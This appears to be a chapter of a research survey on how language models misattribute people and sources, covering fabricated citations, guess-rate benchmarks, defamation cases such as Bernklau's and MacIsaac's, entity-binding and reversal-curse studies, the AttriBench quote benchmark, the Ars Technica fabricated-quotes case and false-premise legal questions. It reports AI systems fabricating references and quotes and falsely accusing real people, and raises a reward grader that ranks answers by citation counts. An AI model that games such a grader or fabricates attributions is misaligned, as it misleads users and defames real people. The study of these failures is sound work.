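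Among the models with later training, asking for citations raised the share of answers with fabricated references from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%. Naboulsi also trained a simple grader that used only surface features, such as the number of citations, and it ranked a final model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. A grader that does not check references could therefore reward fabrication. But the models may have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible cause, and that proving this would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

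### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge that does penalise errors. A wrong answer cancels out a right one, and declining costs nothing, so a guess pays only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering, and do not focus on authorship. The test also measures how often a model guesses when it does not know, as

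guess rate = wrong answers / all answers that are not fully correct,

where the bottom line includes partial answers and refusals. The company calls this the "hallucination rate".

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is also 4% at medium effort, so the setting may matter as well as the model. Differences this large suggest that developers have considerable control over guessing. Models can also refuse often when asked about references. Claude Opus 4.8 declined half its prompts in a test on missing biomedical references.

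A model can have a low guess rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest overall score, 67 on a scale from −100 to 100. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the scoring rules imply, Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it did not answer correctly.

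Overall scores have risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best scored 13. Fable 5.2 reached 67, even though Artificial Analysis had since removed questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.2 would still give about 12 wrong answers to 100 of the test's questions, while a model that knew only half the answers but had a guess rate of 4% would give two wrong answers.

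## A reporter named as the criminal: facts attached to the wrong person

Martin Bernklau spent decades covering criminal trials in Tübingen, south-west Germany. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to see what it said about his articles. Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on the bereaved. All three descriptions belonged to defendants in cases he had reported on, according to *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, an article on the German technology news site heise. In one answer, Copilot added that he had confessed in court and felt ashamed. It also gave out his address and telephone number and, on request, directions.

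The crimes were real, but someone else had committed them. Bernklau had only reported on them, and Copilot named him as the criminal. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it credited Andrej Karpathy with the ImageNet paper, which was real but written by someone else. Copilot failed at what researchers call *entity binding*, which means keeping track of which property or act belongs to which person or thing.

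The error was hard to correct. Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it on the grounds that no real person had made the statements. After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared for a few days and then came back. By late September 2024, Copilot answered questions about the case with a fixed reply stating that Bernklau was not guilty. European law gives people a right to have false information about them corrected, but heise points out that the makers of language models cannot simply delete one false statement. OpenAI has said that it can only filter out everything about a person, including true statements. Nearly two years later, Ibrahim (2026) used the case in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* to illustrate how hard it is to hold anyone accountable.

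In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, blames the training text. He says Bernklau's name appeared for years next to words about abuse, violence and fraud, so those words became the most likely to follow it. Bernklau suspects much the same. This explanation is plausible, but Thorne only presumes that the articles were in the training text, and Copilot can also search the web. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* describes an answer with links to videos about the Nuremberg trials, the opening of a Hitler museum and a footballer singing the national anthem. Only the fourth linked video came from Bernklau. Copilot may therefore have learned the false association in training, formed it while reading pages it had just retrieved, or both.

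### Two men called MacIsaac

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax in Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing a Google AI Overview, one of the generated summaries that often appear above search results. According to MacIsaac, the summary stated that he had convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child over the internet, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. All of this was false. The Canadian Press reported in *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) that MacIsaac later learned the content came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. The First Nation apologised publicly.

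It is unclear whether Google did. MacIsaac said in December that it had, but in the lawsuit he filed in February 2026, he said it had offered no apology or full retraction. He sought 1.5 million dollars, arguing that Google had published the summary itself rather than merely pointing to someone else's story, according to the radio station CKOM's website. He dropped the suit on 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so it never established whether Google was liable. A court in another country has accepted a similar argument, finding that Google had produced and disseminated the content in question (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). Google says it will appeal. The UTS article also describes an Australian case that looks closer to Bernklau's. In 2025, Google's summaries of a story about a child's murder picked up the name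 of the newspaper's illustrator, who was credited beside the artwork.

Google seems to have merged two people who shared a surname, while Copilot confused the writer of a text with the people it described. MacIsaac could trace the false claims to particular articles, so his case points more clearly to a mistake in reading web pages.

Laboratory experiments can show how a model matches facts to people and how that matching can fail, but they do not establish what caused any of these incidents. Finding the cause would require a record of what text the system retrieved and how it computed the answer.

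### How a model pairs people with facts

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model needs the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which it learned in training, and the link between Bob and Thailand, which it can get only from the text.

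They propose that the model gives each pair an internal label, which they call a binding ID. Alice and France get label 1, and Bob and Thailand get label 2. The label does not depend on the particular names. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's label. In the hidden states, the label seems to be simply added to the content:

state(Alice) = f(Alice) + p₁, state(France) = g(France) + c₁,

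state(Bob) = f(Bob) + p₂, state(Thailand) = g(Thailand) + c₂.

Here f represents the name and g the country, p₁ and c₁ are the two halves of label 1, and p₂ and c₂ are the two halves of label 2.

If this is right, swapping the labels should swap the answers, even though the text stays the same. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference c₂ − c₁ by averaging hidden states over many texts. They added it to the state of the first country and subtracted it from the state of the second. With label 2 on France and label 1 on Thailand, the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often Llama 30B, a model from Meta, still gave the answer that the text supports.

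| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The two countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The two people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing. Exchanging both sets of labels disturbed the model more than exchanging one, but accuracy recovered because each person was matched with the right country again. Adding random vectors instead left accuracy at 97% or higher.

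The experiment produces a small version of what happened to Bernklau. The model still has both people and both countries but pairs them wrongly. The researchers found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from the two families they tested, but mostly in artificial sentences with at most a few pairs. On one question-answering task, the model used a different method.

### Order in the text

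The labels partly reflect the order in which things are listed. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama 2 7B lists of what was in each of seven boxes. In one list, Box Z held the coffee, Box M the stone and Box H the map. They found a direction in the model's middle layers that tracks whether a box comes first, second or third. When they moved the model's internal state for Box Z one step along this direction, the model answered that the box contained the stone, and when they moved it two steps, the model answered the map. The steps were not perfectly even, and some repeated an item or skipped one.

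This result and Feng and Steinhardt's can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Feng and Steinhardt moved the hidden states to different positions in the text and found that the answers barely changed. But being second in a list is different from being the twentieth word, and Dai and colleagues used filler words in their tests to separate the two. Feng and Steinhardt also moved the states after the model had computed them, when any label based on order would already have been in place.

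Order works less well in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that it becomes unreliable for items in the middle, and that models then make more use of two other mechanisms. Suppose a text says that Ann loves pie, along with what a dozen other people love, and the question is who loves pie. The model can

- go to the place in the list where pie appeared and take the name from there (the positional mechanism);
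- look for the name that the text paired with the word "pie" (the lexical mechanism);
- follow a pointer that an earlier step has already set to "Ann" (the reflexive mechanism), which works only if Ann is in the text.

A court report is harder than any of these lists. It may name a defendant, several witnesses, a judge and a lawyer, refer to most of them again as "he" or "she", and give the reporter's name only once, at the top. A model that relied on order alone would probably make many mistakes in such a text. None of the three studies tested whether models confuse an author with the people in a story.

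### Why models develop these labels

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall". They then swapped the labels inside the model and counted how often the answer switched to the other person's property. A high rate means that the model uses labels.

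The variety of the training text mattered most. The answer switched in 23% of cases with a vocabulary of five words, and almost every time with larger vocabularies. The rate also fell from 100% to 44% when each word appeared in only one role during training, always as a person or always as a property. The type of network mattered much less. Even a simple network without attention, the component that lets a language model look back at earlier words, reached 100%.

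In a related task without labels, models had to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. If certain words had always played the role of A in training, a model could learn which words were A's instead of learning the pattern. Models trained this way did very well on ordinary tests, but those with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the roles.

Li and Webb studied small models and say it is unclear how their findings carry over, so the findings may not apply to Bernklau's case. Large models train on far more varied text, which should favour proper labels. If the findings do carry over, the model may have assumed that a name close to a crime belongs to someone involved in it. That assumption would often be right, because in most sentences that mention both a person and a crime, the person is probably a suspect or a victim, and only occasionally the reporter.

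### The right pairing, and still the wrong answer

A wrong answer does not prove that the model lost track of which details belong together. In *The Right Source Is Not Enough*, Song, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested two models that take speech as input, MOSS-Audio and MiMo-Audio. In one example, MOSS was given speech saying that a woman's backpack was orange and her suitcase purple. When asked to choose the backpack's colour from four options, it correctly chose orange, but it also chose orange when asked about the suitcase.

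In the main test, MOSS gave the answer that belonged to the other object or event in 15% of 4,096 questions, and MiMo did so in 5%. The researchers used probes on the hidden states halfway through each model to read which of the two utterances the question was about and which option matched each utterance. For the questions the models got wrong in this way, all three readings were correct in 79% of cases for MOSS and 94% for MiMo. In those cases, the hidden states contained the information needed for the right answer, but the model did not use it, much as Galeone and colleagues found with invented names.

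The list of options caused some of the errors. The word "orange" in an irrelevant utterance had already strengthened the option "orange" by the time MOSS chose, whichever object the question was about. When the researchers stopped the later layers from drawing on that utterance, MOSS still gave the answer from it in 131 of 2,048 multiple-choice questions, compared with two when it had to answer in its own words.

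People who ask a chatbot about a person rarely give it four options to choose from, so the most relevant figures may be those for open questions with nothing blocked. On these, MOSS gave the other object's answer about 7% of the time and MiMo about 1%. These rates are modest for specialised speech models, but the texts contained only two facts, each in a plain sentence.

### The reversal curse

So far the pairing has been in the model's input. When a model answers without a source in its input, it has to recall the link between a person and a work from its weights, and it can often do so in only one direction. A model trained on "A wrote B" may be able to say what A wrote but fail to answer "Who wrote B?"

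Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) called this *The Reversal Curse*. To be sure that no model had met the facts before, they invented people and works, then trained GPT-3 and Llama 1 further on sentences such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. GPT-3's results depended almost entirely on the order:

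| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so it showed no sign of having learned the reverse link even weakly. Adding other facts to the training text, stated in both orders, did not help.

They also tested for the effect in facts that GPT-4 had learned in ordinary training. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This part of the study is less conclusive, because GPT-4's later training may have made it less likely to give out information about private people. Both models are now old, but in 2026 Calderon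 and colleagues found that reversed questions were among the hardest for leading models.

Next-word training makes the result less surprising. Training on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" raises the probability of the title given the name. It doesn't directly change the probability of the name given the title, because the name comes first in the sentence. A person who learns that Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies can usually also name him when asked who composed it, but a model needs other training text to learn the link in that direction.

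The reversal curse matters for questions about authorship, which usually start from a work and ask for a name. It fits the Bernklau case much less well. A byline normally comes before the story, so a question about Bernklau follows the order of the text, from the name to the crimes. The reversal curse also explains only why a name is missing. The model must also guess to put a false name in its place.

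### A binding problem in the weights

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that in both the reversal curse and the errors within a text, the model has no single, stable representation of a thing to which it could attach everything it learns about that thing.

They give two reasons. First, a model represents a name one way when reading it and another way when about to produce it. Training on "A wrote B" links A as read to B as produced. Answering "Who wrote B?" requires a link from B as read to A as produced, and the model doesn't automatically treat the two representations of each name as the same thing. Second, the representations of different things overlap, so learning a fact about one also disturbs others.

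Wang and Sun tested the idea by building a model that predicts an internal representation of the next concept instead of its words. The model could answer reversed questions without having seen the facts in reverse, and adding memory layers that kept concepts apart improved it further. This is good evidence that the representations matter, but weaker evidence that binding is the whole explanation, because the new design also changes what the model learns to predict. The argument also doesn't show that the labels Feng and Steinhardt found have any counterpart in the weights.

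Other researchers have changed the training text rather than the model. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names intact so that they stayed readable. This greatly improved answers to reversed questions. Huang and colleagues' remedy for missing citations also relied on added training text.

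The reversal curse largely disappears when the statement is in the model's input. A model given "A wrote B" can usually identify who wrote B. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They had a model write out what follows from the training documents, including the reversed statements, and added the results to the training text. Models trained on the enlarged text did better on reversed questions. But the method depends on the first model interpreting each document correctly. If it confuses the reporter with the defendant, the error goes into the training text in both directions.

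## Who said it: attributing quotes to their authors

Collections of quotations usually print the words first and the author's name after them. The question "Who said this?" follows the same order, so the reversal curse should cause fewer errors here than with papers. Even so, when Berman and colleagues asked 11 models who said each of nearly 8,000 short quotes, the best models named the right person about a quarter of the time.

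The quotes come from AttriBench, a benchmark the team built to test whether models credit some groups of authors more reliably than others. It also measures how often a model leaves out the author when it isn't asked for a name.

### Matching authors for fame

The team started from a collection of 500,000 quotes. About 82% of the quoted authors were White and 64% were men. The White men were also better known, with about three times as many Google results as the Black women. Every model did better on famous authors than on obscure ones, so a gap between groups might have come only from differences in fame.

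To prevent this, the researchers measured fame by the number of Google results for an author's name, on a logarithmic scale. A program took each author from the smallest group and looked for one author of similar fame in each of the other groups. For example, it might match a Black woman with 100,000 results to a Black man, a White woman and a White man with roughly as many. The researchers then used the same number of quotes from each of the four, up to ten. The matches depended on the order in which the program went through the authors, so the team ran it 100 times and kept the run that best combined a large dataset with close matches.

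This produced two datasets:

- 7,964 quotes by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men;
- 7,656 quotes by 3,324 authors, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors, without regard to gender.

The groups in each dataset have almost the same average fame, but individual matched authors typically differ by a factor of about two in their number of search results.

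The team took race and gender labels from Wikidata, a public database. If a label was missing, they used two language models to assign it and dropped the author if the results differed. Most of the race labels came from the models, which is awkward in a study of bias in language models, but a manual check of 200 authors found only two with a wrong label.

### Asking for the author or for the context

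The researchers used two main prompts. In the direct prompt, they asked the model to identify the author of a quote. In the indirect prompt, they asked it to briefly summarise the context in which the quote was written, and did not mention an author. In both, they told the model to answer in one sentence.

In a second condition, the researchers added five quotes and their authors to the prompt. These were the quote in question and the four most similar ones in the dataset. The prompt therefore always included the right author, as it would in a retrieval system whose search never failed.

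With the direct prompt and no author supplied, the strongest models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got about 25–27% right on the first dataset and 21–23% on the second. At least six of the eleven models scored below 10% on both. The table gives GPT-5.1's results on the first dataset. The middle row comes from a further test, in which the team added "mentioning the author if relevant" to the indirect prompt.

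| Request | Right author named, none supplied | Right author named, author supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the author | 26.7% | Nearly 100% |
| Summarise the context, mentioning the author if relevant | 17% | 98% |
| Summarise the context | 13.0% | 96% |

Without help, GPT-5.1 named the right author half as often when the question was about context. Kimi K2.5's rate fell less, from 22.5% to 16.4%, which put it ahead of GPT-5.1. Berman and colleagues conclude that a model may know who the author is but not name them in a more open-ended answer.

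Much of the difference between the two models comes from how often they name anyone. GPT-5.1 gave no name in 58% of its answers about context, and Kimi gave none in 34%. Kimi therefore named the right author more often, but it also named a wrong one in 49% of its answers, compared with 29% for GPT-5.1.

GPT-5.1 was only slightly better than chance at leaving out the names it would have got wrong. It named somebody in 42% of its answers about context. If it had chosen those answers at random, it would have kept 42% of the 26.7% it could get right, or about 11% of all answers. The real figure was 13.0%. This calculation is rough, since the two prompts may bring up different names for the same quote.

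### Two measures of omission

Naming the wrong author and naming no author both lower a model's accuracy, but a wrong name is easier for a reader to catch because they can look it up. When the name is missing, the reader has nothing to check, and the rest of the answer may be entirely true. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.1 could name the novelist Alice Walker as the author of a quote when asked who wrote it, but left her out when asked about the quote's context. It named another author of similar fame in response to both prompts.

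Omission is also not always a mistake. Berman and colleagues do not claim that a model has to name the author when someone asks about context. They want to know whether it does so more often for some groups than for others, and they use two measures, both with the indirect prompt. *Omission suppression* is the probability that an answer names nobody when the prompt does not supply the author:

S(omit) = P(no author named | author not supplied).

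*Evidence-conditioned suppression* is the probability that an answer fails to name the right author even though the prompt contains the name:

S(evid) = P(right author not named | author supplied).

The first measure may include cases where the model doesn't know the author and cases where it leaves out a name it knows. The second measure rules out ignorance, but besides omissions it also counts answers that name one of the other four authors in the prompt.

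### Who gets the credit

When asked directly, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group in the first dataset. Every model was most accurate for White men. In the second dataset, nine of the eleven models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino or Asian authors.

Models also left White men out less often. Omission suppression averaged 10 points lower for them than for White women and Black men, and 15 points lower than for Black women. The table shows both measures for three of the models.

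| Model and condition | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, author not supplied | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.1, author supplied | 3.6% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, author not supplied | 25.8% | 36.0% | 35.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, author supplied | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, author not supplied | 29.1% | 40.7% | 37.4% | 42.1% |
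| Llama 4 Maverick, author supplied | 15.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 25.6% |

Poorer recall of some groups' quotes can't fully explain why GPT-5.1 omitted their names more often. Even if it had named every author it could recall and nobody else, a ten-point difference in recall would have produced only a ten-point difference in omission. The actual differences were 13 to 17 points. GPT-5.1 seems to have had a lower threshold for naming someone, right or wrong, when the quote came from a White man.

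Supplying the author's name removed most of the gap for GPT-5.1 and Kimi. This may be weak evidence of how they treat different groups without help, because a model that names the right author in about 95% of its answers has little room for a gap. Llama 4 Maverick is more informative because it failed to name Black women ten points more often than White men, even though all the names were in its input. Only three of the eleven models named White men significantly more reliably than every other group in this condition, while six did so for White authors in the second dataset.

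These gaps nearly vanished when the prompt named the author and asked the model to mention the author if relevant. The models then named the right person at least about 97–99% of the time, whatever the group. The one-sentence limit applied here too, so it can't explain the missing names.

### Fame, wrong labels and missing tools

Google results are a crude measure of fame. Someone who shares a name with a celebrity will look famous, and an author may be well known online without appearing in a model's training text. The team therefore also counted how often each name occurs in Dolma, an open collection of training text with about three trillion tokens. The two counts correlated well, at 0.85 in the first dataset and 0.77 in the second. For one group in the second dataset, the correlation was only 0.69, so the comparison between races there is less reliable.

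A person can also be famous without being quoted much. An actor may have as many search results as an essayist but be quoted on fewer pages. Berman and colleagues therefore searched Google for 3,188 quotes from the four race and gender groups, each with its author's name. The typical quote had 30 to 36 results in every group, with slightly more for Black women than for White men, so White men's lead does not seem to come from websites repeating their quotes more often.

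Online quote collections also contain many false attributions, which would cause a benchmark to mark some correct answers wrong. The team discarded any quote that the collection listed under more than one author, then checked 200 of the remaining quotes by hand and found two with the wrong author. An error rate of 1% cannot explain why the best models failed on three-quarters of the quotes. A misattribution that nearly every website repeats could survive both steps, but a model trained on those websites would probably repeat it too, and the benchmark would mark that answer correct.

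The scores are low partly because the researchers included lesser-known authors, who needed only 1,000 Google results to qualify. Matching authors by fame also shifted the sample towards less famous White men, because there were too few equally famous Black women to pair with the best-known ones. The typical White man had about 180,000 results before matching and 107,000 afterwards. People probably ask chatbots more often about quotes from presidents and celebrated novelists, which the models would attribute more accurately. The researchers also didn't ask the models for other facts about the same authors, so the scores can't show whether the models are especially bad at quotes.

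The models had no access to search, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. Both choices probably lowered the scores. Reasoning helped models recall stored facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests, and the runs with the author supplied suggest that a successful search would help far more. But a real search may turn up a page that credits the wrong person. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may be able to identify more of the authors but won't necessarily mention an author more often when the question is about something else.

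The gap between White men and everyone else remains despite these doubts, but the experiment doesn't explain it. A cleaner test of bias would change only the author's name. Jiangen He did this with lists of references in a 2025 study that Berman and colleagues describe. Models asked to choose the relevant references preferred those with male authors. Nobody can do the same with a real quote, because changing the name would make the attribution false.

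Models may also guess an author's background from the writing style. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three students' answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The students were a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and the models had to match each answer to its writer. The boy had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 matched it to him in 33 of 36 attempts, but DeepSeek V4 did so in only 4 of 42 and usually chose the woman instead.

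Three short texts cannot show how common such mistakes are. But if models guess in a similar way when they have only partly memorised a quote, they may favour the kind of person they associate with its style. White men wrote much of the original quote collection. If they also wrote most of the quotes in the training text, such guesses would be right more often for quotes by white men. This could explain only part of the gap, because a model would first have to narrow thousands of possible authors down to a few.

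### Words that Scott Shambaugh never wrote

In AttriBench, the model has to identify who said a real quote. A model can also attribute an invented quote to a real person.

On 13 February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an account that he identified as an AI agent, and a blog post attacking him then appeared under the agent's name. The Ars Technica article included several quotes that it attributed to Shambaugh's blog but that he had not written. In one, he supposedly warned that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

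Ars Technica confirmed the error two days later. In a statement reproduced by 404 Media, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher said the article had attributed "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" to someone who had not said them. He called this a serious failure, apologised to Shambaugh and said a review of recent work had found no other cases.

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and one of the article's two authors, gave the fullest account of what the tool did. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that Edwards was working in bed with a fever and wanted to pull exact quotes from Shambaugh's blog post. He first tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, but the tool refused on content-policy grounds because the post described harassment. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended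 up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into the article as direct quotes.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh had guessed at a different cause. His blog blocks AI programs, so he suspected that ChatGPT had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotes instead. Edwards's version is more likely to be right because he was there, unlike Shambaugh, although he was ill at the time and is relying on memory.

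The two explanations call for different remedies. Giving ChatGPT the text would have solved the problem if it could not read the post, but if Edwards is right, it already had the text. A model can copy its input word for word or paraphrase it smoothly, and readers can't tell which it did without checking the original. It is unclear whether ChatGPT presented its paraphrase as a quotation or Edwards mistook it for one. Either way, the article cited a real blog post that did not contain the quoted words, so the error is closest to an unsupported citation.

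The mistake would have been easy to catch. The blog post was public, and searching it for any of the quotes would have shown that the quote was missing. Edwards admitted that he had not compared the quotes with the original, and evidently no one else did before the editors published the article. Shambaugh, who could have spotted the problem at once, says Ars Technica never contacted him. The site's written policy already banned AI-generated material unless the article clearly labelled it, but a reporter who believes a quote is genuine has no reason to label it.

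Ars Technica withdrew the whole article instead of correcting the quotes. 404 Media reports that this happened on the day of publication, while TheWrap says it happened two days later, when Fisher's note replaced the text. Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site had dismissed Edwards by the end of the month. Edwards said the other author had played no part in the error.

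Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reports that The New York Times also printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as if he had said it. Lawyers have put false quotations into court filings. More editing does not necessarily prevent these errors. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that a book about truth went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes and still came out with 26 faulty quotes.

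## "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in Obergefell?": accepting a false premise about who

Ruth Bader Ginsburg was one of the five justices in the majority in Obergefell v. Hodges, the 2015 case in which the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to same-sex marriage. The four dissenters were John Roberts, Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito (Griffin, 2015, *Dissenting Justices in Obergefell committed original sin against marriage equality*).

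The question "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in Obergefell?" contains a false premise, which is an untrue assumption built into a question. She did not dissent, and a correct reply has to say so. A model that instead explains her reasons for dissenting has accepted a false attribution.

The question comes from Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), which uses it to illustrate how a model might treat a false premise as true but does not report any model's answer. ChatGPT had already made the same mistake without a user suggesting it. In January 2023 the legal news site SCOTUSblog asked ChatGPT 50 questions about the Court, and it got 21 right. When asked for three noteworthy opinions by Ginsburg, it named two real ones and a dissent in Obergefell, in which she supposedly wanted to leave same-sex marriage to the states. The site then asked in a new chat whether Ginsburg had dissented.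 ChatGPT got that wrong too, and wavered under further questioning, according to Romoser's *No, Ruth Bader Ginsburg did not dissent in Obergefell*. Ginsburg was famous for her dissents, so ChatGPT may have made a plausible guess, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it credited Andrej Karpathy with the ImageNet paper.

Ed Bershitskiy repeated the test for SCOTUSblog in *ChatGPT and the Supreme Court, two years later*. Three newer OpenAI models got 29, 36 and 45 of the 50 questions right. The invented dissent did not reappear, and when Bershitskiy challenged the correct answer, ChatGPT responded that he was wrong. But one of the three models, GPT-4o, made up a quote from Chief Justice Roberts. The correct answer about Ginsburg is also weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because the newer models' training text may have included articles about the original mistake.

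### Who wrote the opinion?

The same four researchers had tested such errors on a much larger scale in *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024). They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts (the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts) and put 14 kinds of question to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. All four models are long out of date, and none could search case law, unlike many of the research tools lawyers now use.

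One task gave models the name and citation of a case and asked who wrote the majority opinion. For Supreme Court cases, the models were wrong 80–88% of the time. The worst model, Llama 2, did about as badly as picking one of the nine sitting justices at random, which would be wrong about 89% of the time. For appeals court cases, every model was wrong at least 95% of the time.

In another task, the models had to give a case's citation, which includes the volume and page where the opinion appears. For Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 got 62% of citations and 80% of authors wrong. GPT-3.5 also did worse on authors, but PaLM 2 and Llama 2 did worse on citations. The two OpenAI models' results may reflect how often citations appear in the training text rather than a specific weakness with authorship. Later opinions usually repeat a case's citation when they rely on it, and often don't mention who wrote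 the earlier opinion.

The models also attributed far too many opinions to a few justices. According to Dahl and colleagues, Llama 2 too often named Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century justice who wrote the Amistad opinion, and PaLM 2 too often named John McLean, who is better known for his dissents. An earlier Stanford HAI article on a first version of the study says it was GPT-3.5 that over-credited Story. Neither account explains the difference.

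### Dissents that never happened

For the false-premise test, the researchers paired real cases with real judges who had not dissented in them, then asked the models about those judges' nonexistent dissents. They used 1,000 cases from the Supreme Court and 1,000 from the appeals courts. An answer counted as an error if it complied with the request. In a second test, they asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled a case that it had never overruled. The table shows these error rates and those for naming the author of a Supreme Court opinion.

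| Model | Wrong author, Supreme Court | Accepted false dissent, Supreme Court | Accepted false dissent, appeals courts | Accepted false overruling, Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 69% | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 34% | 41% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 82% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 88% | 0% | 2% | 3% |

GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, but it accepted twice as many false dissents as GPT-3.5. The results don't suggest that false premises about people are especially hard to reject. GPT-4 accepted them more often than false premises about overruling, but GPT-3.5 accepted them much less often, and the other two models accepted both at similar rates.

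Llama 2's near-perfect scores are misleading. It often replied that the case or the justice did not exist, although both were real, and the researchers counted this as rejecting the premise. Every premise in the test was false, so a model that rejected everything would have made no errors.

### How newer models do

No test published in 2026 seems to focus on false premises about authorship. The closest evidence comes from questions about health, science and general knowledge.

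Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested six models that can reason step by step before they answer, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They started with about 13,000 claims, some true and some false. Most came from a game in which players write claims about Wikipedia articles that are meant to fool other players. The researchers turned each claim into questions at five levels of insistence. Applied to Ginsburg, the levels would look roughly like this:

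1. Did Ginsburg dissent in Obergefell?
2. I think Ginsburg dissented in Obergefell. Is that right?
3. What evidence is there of Ginsburg's dissent in Obergefell?
4. Write an article about how Ginsburg dissented in Obergefell.
5. Write a report proving that Ginsburg dissented in Obergefell, and cite authoritative sources.

Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. The reasoning models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims on average across the five levels, and 37–70% at the most insistent level. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points compared with the same models when they reasoned less or not at all.

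The averages should be interpreted carefully because the first level contains no false premise, so a model that gets one of its questions wrong has made an ordinary factual error. The last two levels also change both the tone and the task. Someone who asks for a report proving a claim may want one-sided writing, and a model can supply it without treating the claim as true, though the report would still mislead a user who believed the claim.

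Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. About 12% of these answers contained invented evidence, nearly always at the two levels that ask for an article or report. A false premise may therefore also lead to a fabricated reference if the user asks for sources about something that never happened.

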